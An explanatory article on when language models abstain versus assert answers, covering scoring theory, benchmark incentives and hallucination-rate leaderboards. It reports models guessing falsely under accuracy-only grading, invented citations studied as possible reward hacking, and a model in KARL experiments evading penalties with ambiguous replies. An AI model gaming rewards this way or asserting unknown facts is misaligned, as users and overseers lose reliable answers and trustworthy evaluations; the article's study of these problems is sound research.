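# What shifts a model from saying it cannot tell to asserting an answer

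## What it means for a model to abstain or to commit

A language model *abstains* when it withholds an answer to a question for lack of knowledge or evidence, replying instead that it does not know or cannot tell. It *commits* when it gives a substantive answer, whether right or wrong.

A model asked "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" could abstain or commit to an answer. The question has a definite answer, which few people could give from memory. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports the replies of three popular models, none of which gave the correct title or year.

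### Three reasons for not being able to tell

Kalai's dissertation has a title, but the models had not learned it. Asked for a fact like this, a model should state the fact if it has learned it and abstain otherwise.

Other questions have no answer for any model to learn, because they ask about things nobody knows yet or rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes many such questions in its 20 datasets, along with subjective and underspecified ones. A larger model with a better memory has no advantage on these questions, and the right reply is the same for every model.

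Other questions ask about a supplied text or image that does not contain the evidence needed to answer them. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses multi-step questions with one supporting document missing. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs that do not settle the question. Ambiguous questions also belong here. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" There is more than one such film, and adding "2006" makes the question answerable. The particular risk in these cases is that the model may give a plausible answer from its training as if the passage or picture supported it.

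The categories of reasons for abstaining are not sharply separated. Itai and colleagues ask who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel, and classify the question as missing knowledge, but it could equally be classified as a false premise, since it assumes the novel exists. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) groups unknowable questions and insufficient context under the query, and puts missing knowledge under the model.

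### Refusals and hedges

The survey also has a heading, human values, for requests that a model declines because answering could do harm. This is *safety refusal*, which differs from abstention even when the model uses the same words for both, such as "I can't help with that". Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built matched prompts that show the difference. A request for someone's phone number calls for abstention if the person does not exist, and for a safety refusal if the person is real and the number is private.

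A count of refusals can mislead. If a model declines a harmless question about a photograph on safety grounds, the refusal is not evidence that it detected anything missing from the photograph. Suresh and colleagues therefore sort replies into attempted answers, refusals that cite missing evidence, refusals that cite safety, and refusals that give no clear reason.

Hedged answers are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues give the example "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." and call it partial abstention. Suresh and colleagues count hedged answers as attempted answers. This convention is better for studying false answers, because the user still receives the false answer. Studies differ in which convention they use, and the choice affects their results. The grading method also affects results. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked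 three graders against 240 carefully labelled replies. Two were language models, which agreed with the labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of the replies. The third, a fixed rule that matched answers against a list and looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence, agreed on 83.8%. Small differences between studies in how often models abstain may be due entirely to how the replies were graded.

### How a model produces a reply

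A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model first turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. (Qwen3-4B, a small model that Itai and colleagues study, has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers.) Each layer contains an attention block, whose "heads" bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*.

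After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix that yields one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If token *i* has logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

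The model produces "I don't know" as it does any other text, when the tokens that open it score highly enough, so this procedure has no separate step for deciding whether to answer. Nguyen and colleagues define a *commit-abstain margin* as the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive margin favours answering. They report a margin of +3.25 for Qwen 3.5 4B on one unanswerable question. Softmax exponentiates logits, so the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token (exp(3.25) ≈ 26).

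Each block only adds to the residual stream, so researchers can also split a logit into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward blocks. With a suitable approximation for the final rescaling step, they can split the margin the same way and see which parts of the network push towards an answer.

### How training shapes the reply

The logits depend on the model's training, which runs in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of unrelated web text.

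Next comes *fine-tuning on examples*, in which the model learns to answer by training on instructions paired with good replies, still by predicting the next token. *Preference training* works on whole replies. People compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training makes the language model more likely to produce replies that score well and less likely to produce ones that score badly. The newest stage uses *correctness rewards*. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a right answer. Tülu 3 405B, a model with this later training, completes the same prompt about 2006 in two tidy sentences.

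Any of these stages could change how readily a model abstains. Fine-tuning examples may or may not include "I don't know", raters may or may not like it, and a reward given only for correct answers gives it no credit. Research has covered the stages unevenly. At the time of their survey, Wen and colleagues had found no work on abstention in pretraining.

### Confidence, threshold and the error counts

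*Confidence* is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, read from its outputs or its activations (the numbers inside the network). Different ways of measuring it can give different results. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took the probability that a model gave to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question, and separately asked the model to rate its certainty in words. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the logits of "True" and "False".

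A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Raw probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and a simple fix is to divide all logits by a constant before the softmax. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the best constant for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 4.1, which flattens the probabilities a great deal.

Calibration is not enough for good abstention, though. The model's confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of their questions correctly. If it had reported 63.7% confidence on every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated on that set, but its confidence would have been useless for choosing which questions to decline.

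The *threshold* is the level of confidence above which the model answers instead of abstaining. A scoring rule can make a given threshold the best one to use by setting a suitable penalty for errors. A model can also behave as if it had a threshold when nobody has stated one. Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's at about 77%.

*Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. *False commitment* is how often the model answers a question on which it should have abstained, and *false abstention* is how often it abstains on a question it could have answered.

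Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 60 are answerable and 40 are not:

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 50 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The model answers 70 of the 100 questions, so coverage is 70%. Twenty of those answers are wrong: five on answerable questions and all fifteen on unanswerable ones. Risk is 20/70, or about 29%. The false abstention rate is 5/60, about 8%, and the false commitment rate is 15/40, or 37.5%.

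Any of these numbers can mislead when read alone. A model that abstained on every question would have a false commitment rate of zero, but its coverage would also be zero. The table's weakness is that it sorts questions by whether they have an answer, not by whether the model knows it. The five wrong answers in the top row may come from missing facts, in which case the model should have abstained, but they don't count toward the false commitment rate. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their study.

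### Did the confidence rise or did the threshold fall?

A model with 60% confidence in its answer to a question abstains if its threshold for answering is 75%. If it answers after further training, its confidence may have risen to 80% with the threshold unchanged, or the threshold may have dropped to 50% with its confidence unchanged. Both changes produce the same reply, but they need different fixes.

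Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers report faint signals, separates two related quantities. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer tells one kind of case from another, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the observer requires before responding. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to the related decision of whether a model should act, for instance by calling a software tool. Two models in the study had almost the same balanced accuracy, but gemma-2-9b (0.65) rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini (0.64) called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

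For abstention, let H be the share of answerable questions that the model answers and F the share of unanswerable ones that it answers. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

In the table above, H is 55/60 and F is 15/40, which gives d′ ≈ 1.70 and c ≈ −0.53. The negative c means the model leans towards answering. A stricter threshold could cut false commitments from 15 to 6, but with the same sensitivity the model would answer only about 45 of the 60 answerable questions, and false abstentions would rise from 5 to about 15. To make only 6 false commitments and still answer 55 answerable questions, the model would need a d′ of about 2.4. That would require its confidence to separate answerable from unanswerable questions better, which changing the threshold can't do.

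If the threshold has fallen, the remedy is to raise it through instructions, penalties in training, or a cut-off that a separate program applies to the model's confidence. If confidence has risen on questions the model cannot answer, raising the threshold reduces false answers but also loses correct ones, so the better remedy is training or evidence that improves the confidence itself. Dong and colleagues found that the threshold and the confidence can change separately. *Steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, while training on correct labels raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion.

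If a model's confidence rises by the same amount on every question, answerable or not, its replies look exactly as they would if its threshold had fallen. Recalibration would correct the rise in confidence, but detecting it requires measuring confidence separately, because counts of answers and abstentions are the same in both cases. The criterion also reflects any preference for one form of reply, as Dong and colleagues point out. Such effects can be large. In Moon's results, a line in the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, with the stated threshold unchanged at 75%. Risk can also fall simply because a model gets more answers right, which is why *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) treats a model's ability to answer and its ability to identify its own errors as separate parts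 of risk.

"Threshold" describes behaviour. In Kumaran and colleagues' account, confidence forms first and is then compared with a threshold, but they do not claim that a network contains a part for each step.

Several kinds of evidence can help show which of the two has changed. Theory shows which threshold a scoring method rewards, but not whether any model uses it. Surveys of released models count false commitments on a large scale but mostly don't identify the cause. Behavioural experiments get closer to the cause because they measure confidence before offering abstention, or vary the threshold in the instructions. Comparisons of one model before and after a training stage show what that stage changed, if little else changed at the same time. Studies of a network's internals can show that it contains information about whether a question can be answered, and interventions can show whether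 changing that information changes the reply. In experiments with images, researchers can remove the evidence without changing the question.

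## When guessing pays: the argument from scoring

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and takes off L points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points if it answers, and exactly 0 if it abstains. Now set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t), where t is at least 0 and less than 1. Answering is the better choice when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

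Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t, so the penalty sets the best threshold for answering. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. If it has an 80% chance, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points on average, so it should answer.

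| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Wrong answers lose no points, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Even a blind guess on a four-option question is worth a quarter of a point on average, and a penalty of a third of a point for a wrong answer would cancel that out. Some human exams do deduct points for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

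The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the system rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 1 − t, the system should reject when 1 − p > 1 − t, or p < t.

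In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this rule to explain why language models assert things they don't know. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The article revises the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining produces plausible falsehoods ("hallucinations") and that the usual way of grading models then helps preserve them.

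### Why a calibrated pretrained model must err

The argument about pretraining compares generating statements with judging them. Take a finite set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous, and a classifier that has to tell them apart. Half of its test items come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this job. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it erroneous otherwise. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and let err_iiv ("is it valid") be its misclassification rate as a judge. Kalai and colleagues prove that

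err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of misjudging a statement. If the model labels an error valid, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the 1/(2|E|) that the mistake adds to the misclassification rate. If the model labels a valid statement erroneous, it must have given that statement a low probability. When such statements make up much of the training text, a calibrated model must give low-probability statements about the same total probability as their share of that text. There are too few valid ones to account for all of that probability, so the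 rest falls on errors.

For a birthday that never appeared in training, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Assume that people who write about this birthday always state it. A model that knows only that the answer is a date gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it labels every date erroneous and misjudges half of the test items. With δ = 0, the bound on its error rate is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never err, but it would put all its probability on a reply that nobody gives in the training text, so its δ would be 1 and the bound would not require any errors.

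Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to the actual text. If δ is not zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling up or down all the probabilities above the cut-off, so a well-trained model should have a small δ. This kind of calibration is weaker than a match between confidence and accuracy, because a model that spread its probability evenly over every statement would also have a δ of zero.

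The bound matters only where valid statements are hard to tell from errors. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts 2/|E|, δ and a term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. These corrections are large for small datasets. For a calibrated model, they reduce the 20% to about 8% with a million examples and to about 18% with a hundred million.

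Facts seen only once do not account for all false answers. Books and articles are usually mentioned in several places, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database would. Models also miscount letters because they process text as tokens, and more training facts would not fix that.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem either. In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. On a question whose answer it has not seen, it abstains as often as the writers of the training text did on that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its own failure to learn the answer does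 not make it abstain more often.

All of this applies to pretrained models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. But the bound implies that a model that stops making such errors can't stay calibrated to the training text.

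### What the benchmarks give credit for

Later training could teach a model to abstain on what it has not learned, but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. They prove that if a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some answer must be right, so at least one has some chance of scoring 1, while abstaining always scores 0.

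The proof assumes that the question has a right answer other than "I don't know", so it fits cases where the model lacks knowledge better than cases where the evidence is missing. If a question has no answer and the model knows this, guessing and abstaining both score 0. If the answer key lists "cannot tell" as correct, abstaining scores higher. A model that guesses when a photograph doesn't settle the question may have learned to do so from tests with answer keys, but the proof doesn't show that.

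Kalai and colleagues checked how common right-or-wrong grading is in ten benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) from four public leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions; MATH, a set of competition problems; SWE-bench, where a model's software repair must pass the project's tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a false answer.

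*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) comes to the same conclusion about four older benchmarks. It adds that guessing on multiple-choice tests scores better than abstaining even if the model knows nothing, but on tests where the model has to write its own answer, such as the GSM8K maths problems, guessing scores better only if the model has some relevant knowledge.

Ten prominent benchmarks are a small sample, and other measures exist. HELM, a large evaluation project that runs one of the four leaderboards, also has a safety leaderboard that includes questions where the correct answer is that one cannot tell. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, although a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so answering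 raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models each question alone, then added an instruction saying to guess if unsure because only correct answers would earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
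|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

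When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more of every 100 questions but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, fewer than one in ten of the new answers was right. The model had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong, and one sentence in the prompt made it answer them anyway. That sentence didn't change what the model knew, so it probably lowered the model's threshold for answering rather than raising its confidence.

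### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but adding a penalty for errors and stating it in each question. They call this an "explicit confidence target" in the preprint. For example, the instructions in a question might be to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, and the Nature version gives the correct figure.) They want the penalty stated for fairness. Otherwise, either a cautious model or a bold one can come first, depending on the penalty the examiner chose. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every level by adjusting to it.

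The Nature version keeps the main theorems and renames the proposal "open rubrics", a term that also covers questions stating that errors carry no penalty. It credits Chow, whom the preprint does not cite. The largest addition is an experiment on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. They wanted to know which scoring methods would encourage a developer to adopt this simple safeguard.

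When the question stated no scoring rule and answers were graded on ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score. GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42 and Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36, even though both made fewer errors. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every score, and GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

The penalty seems to matter more than its announcement. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the safeguard still helped all four, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty let the models adjust by themselves, which took GPT-5 without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. The article also reports small gains from the safeguard when the models were told that errors carried no penalty, but those gains are not evidence about abstention, because the researchers used a different procedure there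 that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

### Does the incentive reach the model?

The experiment shows which scoring methods would favour a safeguard, but it does not show that scoring made the models guess, because nobody compared models trained under different scoring rules. Developers also normally compute benchmark scores after training and don't use them to update the model's weights.

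Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and so end up selecting models that guess. This is plausible, but they do not measure it, and their own example counts against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA and was less accurate than o4-mini, so accuracy was evidently not the only consideration.

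Scoring affects a model much more directly when a benchmark also supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a case that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* treats separately. With a reward of 1 for an answer verified as correct and 0 for anything else, training adjusts the weights directly according to right-or-wrong grading, so the argument doesn't depend on assumptions about developers' choices.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. His study tries to separate them with 900 questions that ask for well-known sources, obscure but real ones, or sources that do not exist. A model probably cannot produce either an obscure source or a non-existent one, but the honest reply is different in each case. If missing knowledge were the whole explanation,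 the model should behave similarly on both.

Across twelve models at different stages of training, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages after pretraining) to 56.7% after it. Explicitly asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in the three original base models. The rise was not concentrated where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, although Naboulsi had predicted before collecting the data that it would be. He concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, because models that had only learned to follow instructions might also supply citations on request. An experiment that changes the reward during training would be needed to settle the question.

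Even if scoring were proven to make a model answer when it would otherwise say it cannot tell, that would not show whether the model's threshold had fallen or its confidence had risen. The derivation of p > t doesn't show this either, because it identifies the best choice, not how a network chooses.

The rule also assumes that the model knows its chance of being right. Suppose its true chance is 60% but its confidence is 80%. With a penalty of 3, it will answer because it expects to gain 0.2 points, but it will lose 0.6 on average. According to the abstract of *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a pattern recognition paper, Chow's rule likewise stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors. *I-CALM* (2026), a method that uses incentives to encourage abstention, also depends on an uncertainty signal that is available when the model answers.

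Frontier models do not meet this condition well. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Announcing a penalty cannot fix this if the model's confidence is wrong. Penalties in training might help, but they bring other problems. In *KARL*'s (2026) experiments, when a language model had to sort replies into right, wrong and abstained, the model being trained learned to escape the penalty by writing ambiguous replies.

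Wei Xing, an assistant professor, raises a different objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argues that chatbot users want confident answers to every question, and that working out whether to answer takes more computation than guessing. The safeguard in the Nature experiment illustrates the extra computation, since it needs two answers and a comparison where an ordinary chatbot gives one answer. A penalty in a benchmark would not by itself change what users prefer, and a developer could still choose a low threshold for answering in its product.

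Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that performs well at every announced penalty still needs a default for ordinary conversation, and open rubrics do not supply one. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's published guidance for its models, which they cite, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Any penalty greater than zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking, so the guidance is as compatible with a threshold of 5% as with one of 95%.

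## Surveys of released models: how often they answer when they should abstain

Released models answer many more questions than they get right, even when their instructions favour admitting ignorance over giving a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on difficult factual questions. All but one attempted at least 65% of the questions, and none got more than 39% right. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and has since run the test on newer ones.

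### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version of the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or discarded unclear ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Every question has one short, exact answer, so the test measures what models do when they don't know the answer, rather than when the available evidence doesn't settle it.

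The models have no search tools or documents. They are told to give only the answer, but to say clearly if they don't know it, because that is better than getting it wrong.

A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct because it is less precise than the question requires, and 28.0 is incorrect. A reply with an admission of ignorance counts as not attempted, even if it then names two candidates. Suresh and colleagues, by contrast, count hedged answers as attempts.

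If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), and

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The index adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Under the scoring rule derived earlier, a penalty of 1 makes 50% the best threshold for answering, although the models' instructions omit the penalty. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models.

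The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It resembles a false commitment rate that counts all those questions as ones on which the model should have abstained. It can mislead when read without the accuracy. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20, its hallucination rate is 30/50, or 60%. If it then also abstains on 10 questions it used to get right, the rate falls to 30/60, or 50%, although it still gives 30 wrong answers. Its risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, rises from 38% to 43%.

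### The leading models in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous questions, and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. Models did almost equally well on the new version's public and private questions, so there is little sign that developers had trained on the public ones.

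Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score (previously called the index) of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon was not yet generally available when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on it on 28 October.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is 22 of the 32 in every hundred that it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. The same arithmetic gives Carbon an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers on about 5% of the questions.

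The ranking of the two models depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by 9 points. The models would tie at a penalty of about half a point per error, and Carbon leads by 8 points at the test's own penalty of 1 point.

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google began rolling out to selected users in September, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. When Argon doesn't answer correctly, it almost always abstains or gives a partly correct answer, but that happens on about half the test or more. Carbon is at least ten percentage points more accurate but has a somewhat higher hallucination rate.

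Artificial Analysis also includes both measures in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests in which AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. This is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues want, because wrong guesses now lower a model's overall score. But the weighting can give a model almost no credit for knowing more. If Fable 5.1 replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a right answer, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, but its hallucination rate would also rise by about 2 points, from 22/32 to 22/31. The two changes would roughly cancel out in the index.

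### Similar accuracy, very different rates

Several models have almost the same accuracy but differ greatly in how often they abstain:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% |
| | GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% |
| AA-Omniscience, early to mid-2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | about 50% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | about 90% |
| | GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 57% | about 85% |
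| SimpleQA, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 99% |

The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from Jackson and colleagues. The rates for the two Gemini models follow from their Artificial Analysis index scores of 33 and 16, and the rate for GPT-5.5 follows from its score of 20 on Artificial Analysis' later leaderboard.

The SimpleQA figures come from OpenAI's post on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, dated 5 September 2025, which reproduces them from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's document describing the model and the tests run on it. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Artificial Analysis's formula, which the post doesn't use, gives rates of 26/78 (about 33%) for the newer model and 75/76 (about 99%) for the older one. Kalai and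 colleagues found the same pattern, with somewhat different numbers, in their later run on SimpleQA, described above.

Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro got about 56 right and 40 wrong, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about 55 right and 22 wrong. The newer model therefore left about 19 more questions without a full answer. If those 19 had been a random sample of the questions Gemini 3 Pro answered, the newer model would have got about 11 fewer right, but it got only about one fewer. So its extra abstentions were almost all on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, unless new knowledge made up for right answers lost elsewhere.

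The counts could mean that Google raised the model's threshold for answering, or that the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

OpenAI's models changed in a similar way in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with both at maximum reasoning effort. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, so most of the fall must have come from withholding answers. If a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right corrected 4 of its wrong answers and changed nothing else, its hallucination rate would fall only from 92% to about 91%.

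OpenAI's own figures for the same two models are far lower. Its launch announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company then lowered them to 2% and 9.4%, and later restored the original numbers (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both found that Astra hallucinates much less than its predecessor. The rates depend heavily on the test, and Artificial Analysis's are high partly because it picks difficult questions and leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

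### Does size help?

Jackson and colleagues found that among models with public weights, accuracy rose clearly with size, but hallucination rates did not fall consistently. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, got only 16% of the questions right, yet its hallucination rate of 26% was far below those of Grok 4 and GPT-5.

In the September 2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, before the change of version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It is a very small model that does no extended reasoning before it answers. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. Because of its size, MiniCPM5-1B could probably answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have abstained on most of them, and few people would prefer it to Fable 5.1 as a source of facts.

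OpenAI's post on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* suggests why abstaining may be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in the language, but one with some ability has to work out whether it has enough to answer. If this is right, learning more about a subject could make a model guess more often on the questions it still can't answer. More guessing would not be inevitable, since Carbon combines high accuracy with a low rate of guessing.

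### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience leaves out questions that nobody could answer as posed. These are the main subject of AbstentionBench, in which Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 leading models in June 2025. Its 20 datasets include the kinds described earlier, such as questions with false premises, as well as questions that depend on outdated information.

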